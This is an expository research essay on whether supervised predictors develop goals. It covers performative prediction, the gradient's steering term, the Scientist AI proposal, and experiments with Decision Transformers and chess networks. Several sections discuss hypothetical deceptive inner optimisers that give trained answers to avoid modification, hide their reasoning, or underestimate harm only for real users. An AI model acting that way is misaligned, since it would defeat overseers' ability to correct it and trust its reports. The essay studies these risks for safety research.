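Σ p_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z)

The first sum, the accuracy term, shows how to fit the examples better. The second, the steering term, shows how a change in the weights would change the examples themselves. A procedure that follows the steering term makes high-loss examples rarer, so it tends to produce systems that bring about situations they predict well. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, estimate the same term with rewards in place of losses. The steering term is also close to what Butlin means by sensitivity to instrumental value.

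During training on fixed text, a language model would gain nothing by persuading people to give it more computing power, because the words that determine its score already exist. People commonly worry that a model might do this because more computing power would help it predict better.

Most language models, however, are transformers, which use their internal states at earlier words when they predict later ones. The gradient can therefore favour calculations at one word that only become useful several words later. This rewards the model for preparing for later predictions but not for influencing the text, because the later words are the same whatever the model predicted.

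### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose that a model publishes the probability q that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read a high forecast fill their tanks early, so the true probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.6q. If the loss is the squared error, it is (1 − q)² when there is a shortage and q² when there isn't. The expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.6q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.6q)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q)

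| Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Engineers who retrain the model on results will replace each forecast with the frequency of shortages that followed it. A forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.74, then 0.644, then 0.586, moving 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5 each time. At 0.5 the forecast is calibrated, because shortages then occur half the time. But its expected error, 0.25, is the highest of any forecast, because an event with even odds is the hardest to predict.

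A procedure that takes the effect into account moves the forecast away from 0.5. At q = 0.6, the accuracy term is 2(0.6 − 0.56) = 0.08, which pushes the forecast down. The steering term is 0.6(1 − 2 × 0.6) = −0.12, which outweighs it, so the forecast rises until it reaches 1. A forecast that starts below 0.5 falls to 0. In both cases the expected error drops to 0.2, and the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points.

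Publishing 0.8 instead of 1 would not help, because the lower forecast would reassure some drivers and the true probability would fall to 0.68. The expected error would then be 0.232, compared with 0.16 if the true probability stayed at 0.8.

Letting outputs affect the data does not by itself introduce the steering term, as Butlin's point about AlexNet's inputs suggests. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a model that makes a forecast and then, once the outcome is known, receives an ordinary gradient update. The update treats the outcome as fixed, so on average it follows only the accuracy term.

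Methods that compare forecasts by the scores they later receive do include the steering term. Examples are policy gradients, Q-learning, and an automatic search for the training settings that give the lowest total loss over an episode. Researchers have tested the last of these in experiments on hidden incentives. Ordinary business decisions can have the same effect. If a company tried models that forecast 0, 0.5 and 1, and after a year kept the one with the lowest error, it would probably discard the only calibrated one.

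### Stable and optimal predictions

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using the first model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data that result from its own use. In the petrol example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

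Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl) and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Without these conditions, the model may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear it will be congested, so if the forecast probability of congestion is q, the true probability is 1 − q. If the first forecast is 0.9, retraining would make the forecast alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely.

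The petrol forecast goes to an extreme because the true probability moves by more than half as much as the forecast. With a weaker effect, the best forecast can be a milder exaggeration. In one version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.3(q − 0.5), where q is the forecast. The stable forecast is about 0.643, which is also the true probability. The optimal forecast is 0.75, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. This reduces the expected error only slightly, from about 0.230 to 0.225, but a procedure that follows the full gradient will still move to the optimal forecast.

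*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this field, confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that minimise the loss by making use of the model's effect on the data. These algorithms suit a decision-maker who wants low losses, but not someone who wants a predictor without distant goals, because they add a pressure to use that effect which ordinary retraining leaves out.

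Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) take this second point of view in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A strictly proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, provided that forecasts can't affect the outcome. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used for language models both correspond to such rules. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest when forecasts do affect outcomes. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.1 from the true probabilities.

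For yes-or-no questions, changing the scoring rule can make the distortion as small as we like. But the penalties for error must then vary enormously across probabilities, so a model trained this way might predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the distortion arbitrarily small.

A calibrated forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecast of a bank run that is self-fulfilling at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under their formula, retraining takes any forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. A model with no goal could therefore settle on a forecast that is followed by a bank run nine times in ten, only because its first forecast was above 0.6.

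Alignment researchers were discussing this problem before much of the formal work appeared. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed asking a predictor only about situations in which nobody will read its answer. In 2018, Armstrong described a "backwards-facing" predictor, which learns from its past errors. Treutlein and Hudson later showed that such a predictor can converge only to self-fulfilling forecasts. They also argue that a model trained on historical data may learn how the world works, and learn to match its predictions to what it expects, without learning to influence outcomes, because influencing outcomes brings no advantage when the data are already fixed. But they add that a trained model may pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions, even if training set the right incentives.

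### Why the loss leaves the algorithm open

The main objection to drawing conclusions about goals from the gradient is that the loss depends only on a network's outputs, not on how the network arrives at them.

Two networks could be trained on records of petrol shortages from before anyone published forecasts. One estimates the probability of a shortage and reports it. The other makes the same estimate, but reports 0 or 1 if it detects that drivers are reacting to its forecasts. Drivers in the records never react to forecasts, so both networks fit the records equally well and behave differently only after publication begins.

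Hubinger and colleagues made the general case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They discuss inner optimisers, which are trained systems that search for outputs that score well on some objective of their own. Training selects such a system for its outputs, so its objective may match the training objective only on the training examples. They worry most about a system that gives the right answers to avoid being modified. Such a system must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, understand that it is in training, and expect the threat of modification to end.

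The accuracy term does not favour the first of these conditions. Machinery that makes no difference to the outputs receives no gradient, and the common practice of shrinking all the weights slightly at each step tends to remove it. The petrol network's extra check serves no purpose in training, so such a network seems unlikely. The argument is weaker if the steering needs no separate machinery. Some studies of real networks suggest that a network that predicts people well may contain procedures for working out plans. In unfamiliar circumstances, those procedures might start to guide the network's own outputs.

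### Simplicity

If many networks fit the data equally well, the result depends on which of them training finds more easily. Most researchers think training favours simple networks in some sense, but they disagree about whether inner optimisers are simple.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may favour networks that search for outputs that meet an objective, because a search procedure and an objective can take up less space than a long list of suitable responses. Similarly, the rules of noughts and crosses are shorter than a table of replies to every position. This advantage grows with the variety of situations that a network has to handle. But search takes many steps, and a network has only a fixed number of layers to calculate each output, so pressure for speed works against search.

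A compact search would not need a distant goal. In a predictor, it could look for the explanation that best fits the text so far and then stop. Someone who expects distant goals might answer that an honest predictor needs the specific objective of accuracy, while a system planning to deceive its trainers could have almost any objective, including a very simple one, and could work out from its general knowledge that it should give accurate answers for now.

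This comparison seems to favour the honest predictor in supervised learning. Every part of the network already contributes to giving accurate answers, so an honest predictor may not need a stored objective. A deceiver has to make the same predictions and also work out when deception would be useful. This is a judgement about how networks are likely to represent things, and no theorem about the loss supports it.

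### Counting arguments

Another argument tries to avoid such judgements by counting objectives. Few objectives would make a system value giving the trained answers for its own sake, but many would give it a reason to do so as a means to something else. If training could produce any of these objectives, it seems more likely to produce a system with an ulterior aim. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* sets out versions of this argument, mainly for advanced systems that do have goals.

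Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), arguing that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose each input has ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and we train a network on half of them. There are 2⁵¹² ways to label the other half. All are consistent with the training data, but only one is entirely right, and most are right about half the time. From counting alone, we would expect networks to do no better than chance on new inputs. In practice they often do very well, because training strongly favours some ways of fitting the data over others.

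Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network contains a place for a goal, which training fills from a long list of candidates. Like Dennett, they take goals to be patterns in behaviour. On this view, a system has no real goal separate from those patterns, so training cannot select one at random.

Hubinger replied that we should count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, rather than functions. Simple functions then get far more weight than complicated ones, as in the comparison by Orseau and colleagues, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. This correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it also turns the counting argument into a version of the simplicity argument. The odds against a predictor with an ulterior aim would be about a million to one if it took 20 more bits to specify than an honest one, and would be reversed if it took 20 fewer. Nobody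 knows how to measure this difference in description length.

Carlsmith relies on a looser version. If a system could have an ulterior aim in many ways, and we don't know which ones training favours, we should take the possibility seriously without assigning equal probability to each objective. This is reasonable advice about caution, but how much probability it supports depends on what else we know. For supervised learners, we know that the gradient contains no steering term.

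The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he argues that training is unlikely to produce an agentic predictor by accident, because such predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all predictors. Belrose and Pope's objection applies here too, since networks that generalise well are also extremely rare among all the functions that fit the data, yet training routinely finds them.

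### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the most developed attempt to base a safety argument on the absence of a steering term in the training objective. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions (the prior) and a fixed dataset. Separate software decides what to ask the predictor and which answers to release, so that any goal pursuit happens in code that people can inspect.

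Training has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions may reward or select a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of using its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes and the company's trial of three petrol forecasts. The predictor may still learn to forecast effects, including those of its own answers. If asked how likely a petrol shortage would be after a published forecast of 0.9, it should answer 0.74. The surrounding software then looks for a forecast that remains correct once published, which here is 0.5. If there are several, the software chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as a lower risk of harm.

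The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses reshufflings of the future. A permitted reshuffling leaves the past unchanged and swaps future possibilities while preserving their prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor with a hidden aim could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a rise whenever it is below 10 and a fall whenever it is above. But swapping up and down throughout the future gives a mirror image with the same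 prior probability. An invariant predictor must favour −10 as strongly as 10, so it can't steer the number to 10 from both sides.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this protection. An invariant predictor could still guide the number towards 0, because the mirror image of 0 is 0. They prove that the exact posterior is invariant, but a partly trained network may happen not to be, so they impose the requirement on the training process and not on every network produced along the way. They also say the requirement is difficult to test from the outside.

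### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary training to predict fixed text also lacks a steering term. Bengio and colleagues worry that it may still give a model goals, because a model that learns to continue what people write may imitate their drives, including self-preservation. The second part of their design therefore concerns the training data.

Software first converts every source into statements that are either true or false. Measurements, computation results and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, which is recorded only as a claim the society made in 2025. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upwards" is a separate statement, which the predictor has to assess using everything else in the data.

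To make the predictor form such judgements, a second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the records. Whenever a record reports a claim, one proposal must be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to be useful, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people in different places have written about it. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the intended result as a predictor that can evaluate people's claims and goals without adopting them.

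This is a plausible remedy for imitation, but Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. They claim that facts will dominate the explanations and that statements will keep their intended meanings, but these are assumptions that engineers need to test. The predictor also does not start from an existing language model, which would be an obvious shortcut.

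### The bound on dangerous predictors

The central theorem is about the predictors that training might produce before it reaches the exact posterior. Designers specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimates, would raise the log-odds of that harm too much if released. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an increase of 1 takes a risk of 1% to about 2.7%.) A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold compared with never answering.

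Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands with similar losses. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band. Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short. In each band the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, and the theorem gives no information.

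The safety case therefore depends on R and C being small, and on several further conditions:

| Condition | What it contributes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Makes R small | An argument that serious harm needs many coordinated errors |
| Training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors | Makes C small | The absence of any signal from consequences |
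| The posterior is the only minimum of the training objective | Makes the loss a measure of distance from honest answers | A requirement on the design |
| Training covers the questions that the guardrail asks | Makes dangerous errors count towards the loss | A requirement on the design |
| Exact posterior answers, released through the guardrail, are safe enough | Makes the end point of training safe | Designers must check or assume it for each harm |
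| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data | Keeps the target itself from steering | An assumption |

The fifth condition is necessary because many answers that each pose an acceptable risk could together pose an unacceptable one. An appendix gives a weaker result that does not rely on the second condition. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so using it becomes as safe as using the posterior itself. This result does not cover what training might produce before then.

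### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

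They present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the mistakes would not be independent in the case the inner-optimiser objection describes, because one rule, such as "underestimate this harm whenever a real user is involved", would produce all 10,000 of them. Odds of 10²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to one correspond to about 66,000 bits, and a network might need far fewer bits to encode the rule. If networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, as Hubinger supposes in his reply to Belrose and Pope, such predictors could be much more common than the calculation suggests, though still rare.

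Bengio and colleagues give two answers to worries about an inner optimiser. Training includes questions about harm, so the optimiser's mistakes would add to the loss, and its planning would tend to show up in the explanations the system has to give. Both answers have force against a predictor that is consistently wrong about harm, but less against one that can tell training questions from real ones and reasons in ways it never puts into words. They concede that unspoken reasoning remains possible and rely on the rarity argument to address that possibility.

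An appendix replaces the simple product with a more detailed bound for each loss band:

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions on which a predictor could deviate from the posterior, and dΨ measures how rare dangerous patterns of deviation are. The other terms count against safety. K accounts for accidental links between danger and the features that guide training, K₀ for the bias of the random starting weights, and N for the number of different harmful patterns.

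To see what this requires, we can put numbers into the simplest case in the appendix, where deviations are equally likely in every direction. Suppose d is a million and causing the harm involves m = 10,000 independent deviations. A typical predictor then has 1% of its total squared deviation in the harmful directions. If danger requires 50%, dΨ is about 807,000, but if it requires only 2%, dΨ is about 1,960. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to be of the same order as m, so both terms would be negligible beside 807,000 but could easily exceed 1,960.

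The bound is therefore useful only if a dangerous predictor has to concentrate much of its error on questions about harm. That is plausible late in training, when little total error remains, but harder to justify earlier. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the rarity can disappear if harmful deviations lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

They suggest that researchers train many predictors and look for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it. The theorem does not cover misuse, honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, hostile queries, interactions between predictors, or agents built around the predictor. Because it measures safety by the posterior's estimates, it also gives no protection against hazards that are not evident from the data.

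### Objections to a sharp line between predictors and agents

Bengio and colleagues first proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and some objections to that version also apply to the new one. A commenter on the forum post that announced it, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, thought the post distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. The commenter's example was a classifier trained to rate chess moves, which would become a chess player once someone played the moves it rated highest.

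Another commenter replied that an agent is worrying because, if people responded differently to its outputs, those outputs would change to bring about the same outcome. This is close to the criterion of causal adaptation. Except for self-fulfilling forecasts, an honest predictor's answers would not change in this way, because they depend on what is true. The same applies to the chess classifier's ratings and the labels in the zookeeper example.

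The same commenter preferred to think of a spectrum, with training more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it depends more on outcomes, over longer periods, with more of the world between the system and its score. A system trained on a company's share price is near the dangerous end, and a predictor trained on fixed data is near the other. A spectrum seems a fairer conclusion from the gradient than a strict division, because we can count the missing steering term as evidence about what training will produce without assuming that it rules anything out.

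Another comment raises a problem with the spectrum itself. If pursuing goals helps a system become capable, a method that discourages it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra power might bring back some of the agency. The commenter's extreme case was drawing random weights repeatedly until a network happened to have a low loss. This procedure uses no information about consequences and leaves the fraction of dangerous networks in each loss band unchanged, so C in the theorem would be 1. Yet the commenter doubted that anyone would consider it safer than ordinary training. Its safety would depend entirely on R, the fraction of low-loss networks that are dangerous to begin with, which nobody has measured.

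## Experiments on the behaviour of supervised learners

Researchers have built small tests in which a predictor can lower its future loss by influencing its own data. Without a steering term, ordinary training shouldn't produce predictors that do this, but a procedure that compares systems by their later results might. In other experiments, supervised learners attempt tasks that normally take planning, such as reaching a requested score or winning at chess, and their mistakes are often more informative than their successes.

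### Predictors that could influence their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simple test in which a learner with no inputs repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero at the next step.

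Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives a total expected squared error of 2 at every step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first from the next step on, which brings the total down to about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes this trade.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost never failed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of training steps, the loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the test.

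The loss was the same squared error throughout, so the loop explains the difference. Noise in the data can push a learner's second prediction above 0.5. Gradient training pulls the prediction back towards zero, because the loss compares it only with the number that came up. In the meantime, the learner has an easier first number to predict, so it scores well and the loop copies it. Larger populations contain more such outliers, and shorter intervals give the loop more chances to copy them.

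In a companion test that used rewards, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more on the current move, but having cooperated on the previous move added a whole point. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so they should have defected. Population-based training again led to frequent cooperation. When a policy-gradient method replaced population-based training as the outer loop, cooperation appeared only if the loop added up rewards over more than one step.

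In one control, Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so in its records cooperation mostly followed cooperation, which made cooperation look about as good as defection. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an invented memory of a bad defection and a favourable first state. So a system that learns from rewards can come to cooperate without an outer loop. The same process can't occur in the supervised test, because the training signal for the second prediction doesn't depend on the first number.

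Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A small network learned to predict which type of article each visitor would click, and showing an article raised visitors' interest in that type. Population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but it also changed the visitors' interests and the mix of visitors faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. The simulation had this influence built in, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such an effect but not how large the effect is on real sites.

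As a remedy, they proposed moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from its own influence. This worked in the two simple tests, though some cooperation remained with small populations and very short intervals. It failed on the news site, probably because the visitors in each copy had come to differ. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 is stricter, because it would rule out such an outer loop altogether.

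It would be odd to credit any single learner in the supervised test with a goal, since each one consists of two numbers. A learner whose second number has settled at 0.6 makes its task easier much as a well-placed rock blocks a pipe. If someone fixed its weights and removed the effect of its predictions, it would keep predicting 0.6, whereas the population and the loop together would adapt.

### Networks that aim at a requested score

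Supervised learning can produce behaviour directed at an outcome without an outer loop if the outcome is part of the input. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recorded episodes to predict the action taken at each step. The network received the situation, the recent history and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. In use, someone supplies the return they want, and after each action a program subtracts the reward just received from that figure.

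The two-door maze shows why this works. Suppose the recorded player picks a door at random and always opens the box. Episodes that start with the left door total 11, and those that start with the right door total 3. The network therefore learns to go left from "hallway, 11" and right from "hallway, 3". A network trained to imitate the same records without the totals would go left half the time. The loss still compares each action only with the recorded one. The information about where the left door leads comes from the total of 11, which is calculated after the episode ends.

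Chen and colleagues tested this in a game with three rooms. The first room contains a key, the second is empty, and the third has a door where the player earns a reward only if it picked up the key. All the training data came from random play.

| Method | Success after 1,000 episodes | Success after 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitation of successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
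| Conservative Q-learning | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitation of all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Random play | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The network had learned to fetch the key by training on records of players who picked it up by accident. Q-learning did badly because it has to pass credit back through many steps. Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that most of the performance came from sorting the records by outcome. The transformer design seems to matter less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small, simple network that also receives a target return matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of movement tasks.

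It is less clear where the goal is. The network's returns rose and fell with the returns Chen and colleagues requested, and in some games matched them almost exactly. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes such a network as, ideally, a family of policies, one for each target. If you ask for 3 in the maze, the network goes right, although 11 is available. A system that wanted a high score would not do this. The weights encode which actions go with which scores, and the aim comes from the person who types in the number. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) argues that the network needs only the current target, not the earlier ones. If so, changing that one number is enough to change the system's apparent goal.

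*DT-JEPA* (2026) lists successors to the Decision Transformer that accept a demonstration of the task or a description of future states as the request, instead of a score.

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* draws a stronger conclusion. It proposes a program that uses a sequence model to predict the total future reward after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. According to the essay, the resulting system would likely seek power like any other maximiser. That may be true of the program and model together, but the program does the maximising, and the model still only predicts. The essay describes asking the model for a high score as a faster but less reliable substitute for comparing actions this way.

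This system also meets one of Butlin's conditions for agency but not another. Information about what follows each action influences its training, which was not true of the mimic that copied a list of moves. But the training's function is to match the records at every level of return, including the low ones, rather than to raise the return.

### Mistaking luck for skill

The failures of these networks show how asking for a score differs from pursuing one. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned network chooses action a in state s, for a requested return g, with probability

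β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded players chose a, and the fraction measures how much more often that choice led to a return of exactly g. The formula does not use the other returns that a might bring.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling task around this gap. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The records contain both equally often, so a third of the episodes that earned exactly 1 came from the gamble. A network asked for 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, for an average of

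(1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) ≈ −0.17

A trained Decision Transformer averaged no better than −0.02 whatever return the researchers requested, while conservative Q-learning earned the full return of 1. More data doesn't help, because in the records of lucky gamblers, gambling is followed by a win. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the network won about 60% of games whether it was trained on 5% of the data or all five million frames.

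Paster and colleagues addressed this problem by grouping episodes so that the grouping carried no information about chance events, and labelling each episode with its group's average return. The network then earned 1 in the gambling task and won up to 80% of the 2048 games. In Connect Four, it could reliably win or lose on request. This version takes proper account of what its actions tend to cause, but it has no more preference for winning than before.

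Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved how far the achieved return can fall short of the requested one. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the expected shortfall is at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

where H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and α is the share of records that reached the requested return. Take 10 steps and an ε of 0.001. If a tenth of the records reached the target, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If one in a thousand did, the bound rises to about 100, which says nothing, since the highest possible return is 10. The method works when the world is predictable and the data already contain good episodes.

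### Combining parts of different episodes

Return-conditioned networks also have trouble with stitching, which means joining a good beginning from one episode to a good ending from another. Suppose that, in the records of the maze, players who start in the hallway either go right and earn 3, or go left, earn 1 and leave the box closed. Other players start in room A and open the box for 10. Q-learning combines these episodes because its estimate for the left door includes its estimate for the box. The return-conditioned network is trained on the same records, where the highest total from the hallway is 3, earned by going right. If you ask it for 11, the training data don't determine what it will do.

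Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a similar example to show that this problem remains even with unlimited data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching the central limitation of the approach.

Recent results are less one-sided. *MSPR* (2026) compares methods that learn to reach a given place from short fragments of movement, none of which reaches the destination. In one maze, supervised imitation scored 45 and the best method scored 93, but two methods that learn value estimates scored 44 and 34. In a large maze that the learner sees through images, imitation scored 24, and every other method but one scored 15 or less. Some networks evidently generalise across fragments even though nothing in the loss connects them.

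How much of this is possible may depend on the kind of stitching. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) distinguishes cases where the recorded episodes share a waypoint from cases where they don't. Value estimates can carry credit across a shared waypoint, but without one, any method has to rely on the network to generalise between different but similar situations.

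*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) proposes another repair, giving the supervised learner an estimate of how likely it is to reach the goal and having it maximise that estimate. This improves stitching, but does so by adding an explicit evaluation of consequences.

### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of how much planning skill a supervised learner can acquire. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, using 15.3 billion examples. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move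 and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program doesn't examine any later positions, although the network may do something like looking ahead internally.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the system reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves, while Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorisation can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

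Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to output Stockfish's best move directly. These networks solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that predicted the value of each move. Ruoss and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because a single best move carries less information than a full set of values. Much of the skill is still present without a program that picks the highest-rated move, though one could say that such a program supplies the aim when it is used, as in the earlier example of a classifier that rates chess moves.

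The system plays oddly when it is winning easily. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. In one game, a small version of the network passed up a mate in three and began a mate in five. It has no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch from one winning plan to another and sometimes fails to win. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the system's top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win. The system therefore earned its rating with a little help from Stockfish in finishing games.

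This behaviour is better described as picking moves that Stockfish would rate highly than as wanting to win. But it is weak evidence about supervised learning in general, because the problem might well disappear if the labels counted the moves to checkmate and the input included past moves.

The lack of search shows more directly in the system's blunders. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, and most of its losses were each due to a single tactical mistake. In one game, it strongly favoured a rook capture that Stockfish rejected. One move later, when the consequences were on the board, its evaluation matched Stockfish's.

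The small version also did much worse at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested another network of 270 million parameters on such cases. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Fischer random chess, it adapted its strategy somewhat but remained weaker than engines that search.

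These tests change the starting position but not the aim of the game, so a poor result could mean that the system has the same aim but less skill. A version of chess in which checkmate loses would test the aim separately from skill, as the reversed game of noughts and crosses did.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An imitator can also go wrong because it doesn't distinguish what it did from what it observed. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's behaviour learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize. When the model has to act without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

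They also worked out what happens over many rounds with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has to infer which machine is best.

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should make machine 3 look worse, since a bad machine is three times as likely to fail. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. If the imitator counts its own choice as though the expert had made it, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, change by a factor of

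6 × 1/3 = 2

Each time a machine fails, the imitator becomes more confident in it. In one of three sample runs, it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. In another, it settled on a different bad machine. When Ortega and colleagues removed the imitator's own choices from the evidence, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

These runs used an exact probability model, so they show what a perfect predictor would do, not how often trained networks do it. The problem disappears when the imitator can observe everything that guided the expert, and shrinks when its observations reveal most of it. A commenter on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* regards the whole effect as a case of using a predictor outside its training conditions.

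The example shows that an imitator can reproduce an expert's choices perfectly without doing what the expert was trying to do, which was to win money. The imitator's play keeps its behaviour consistent with what an expert might have done, even while it loses.

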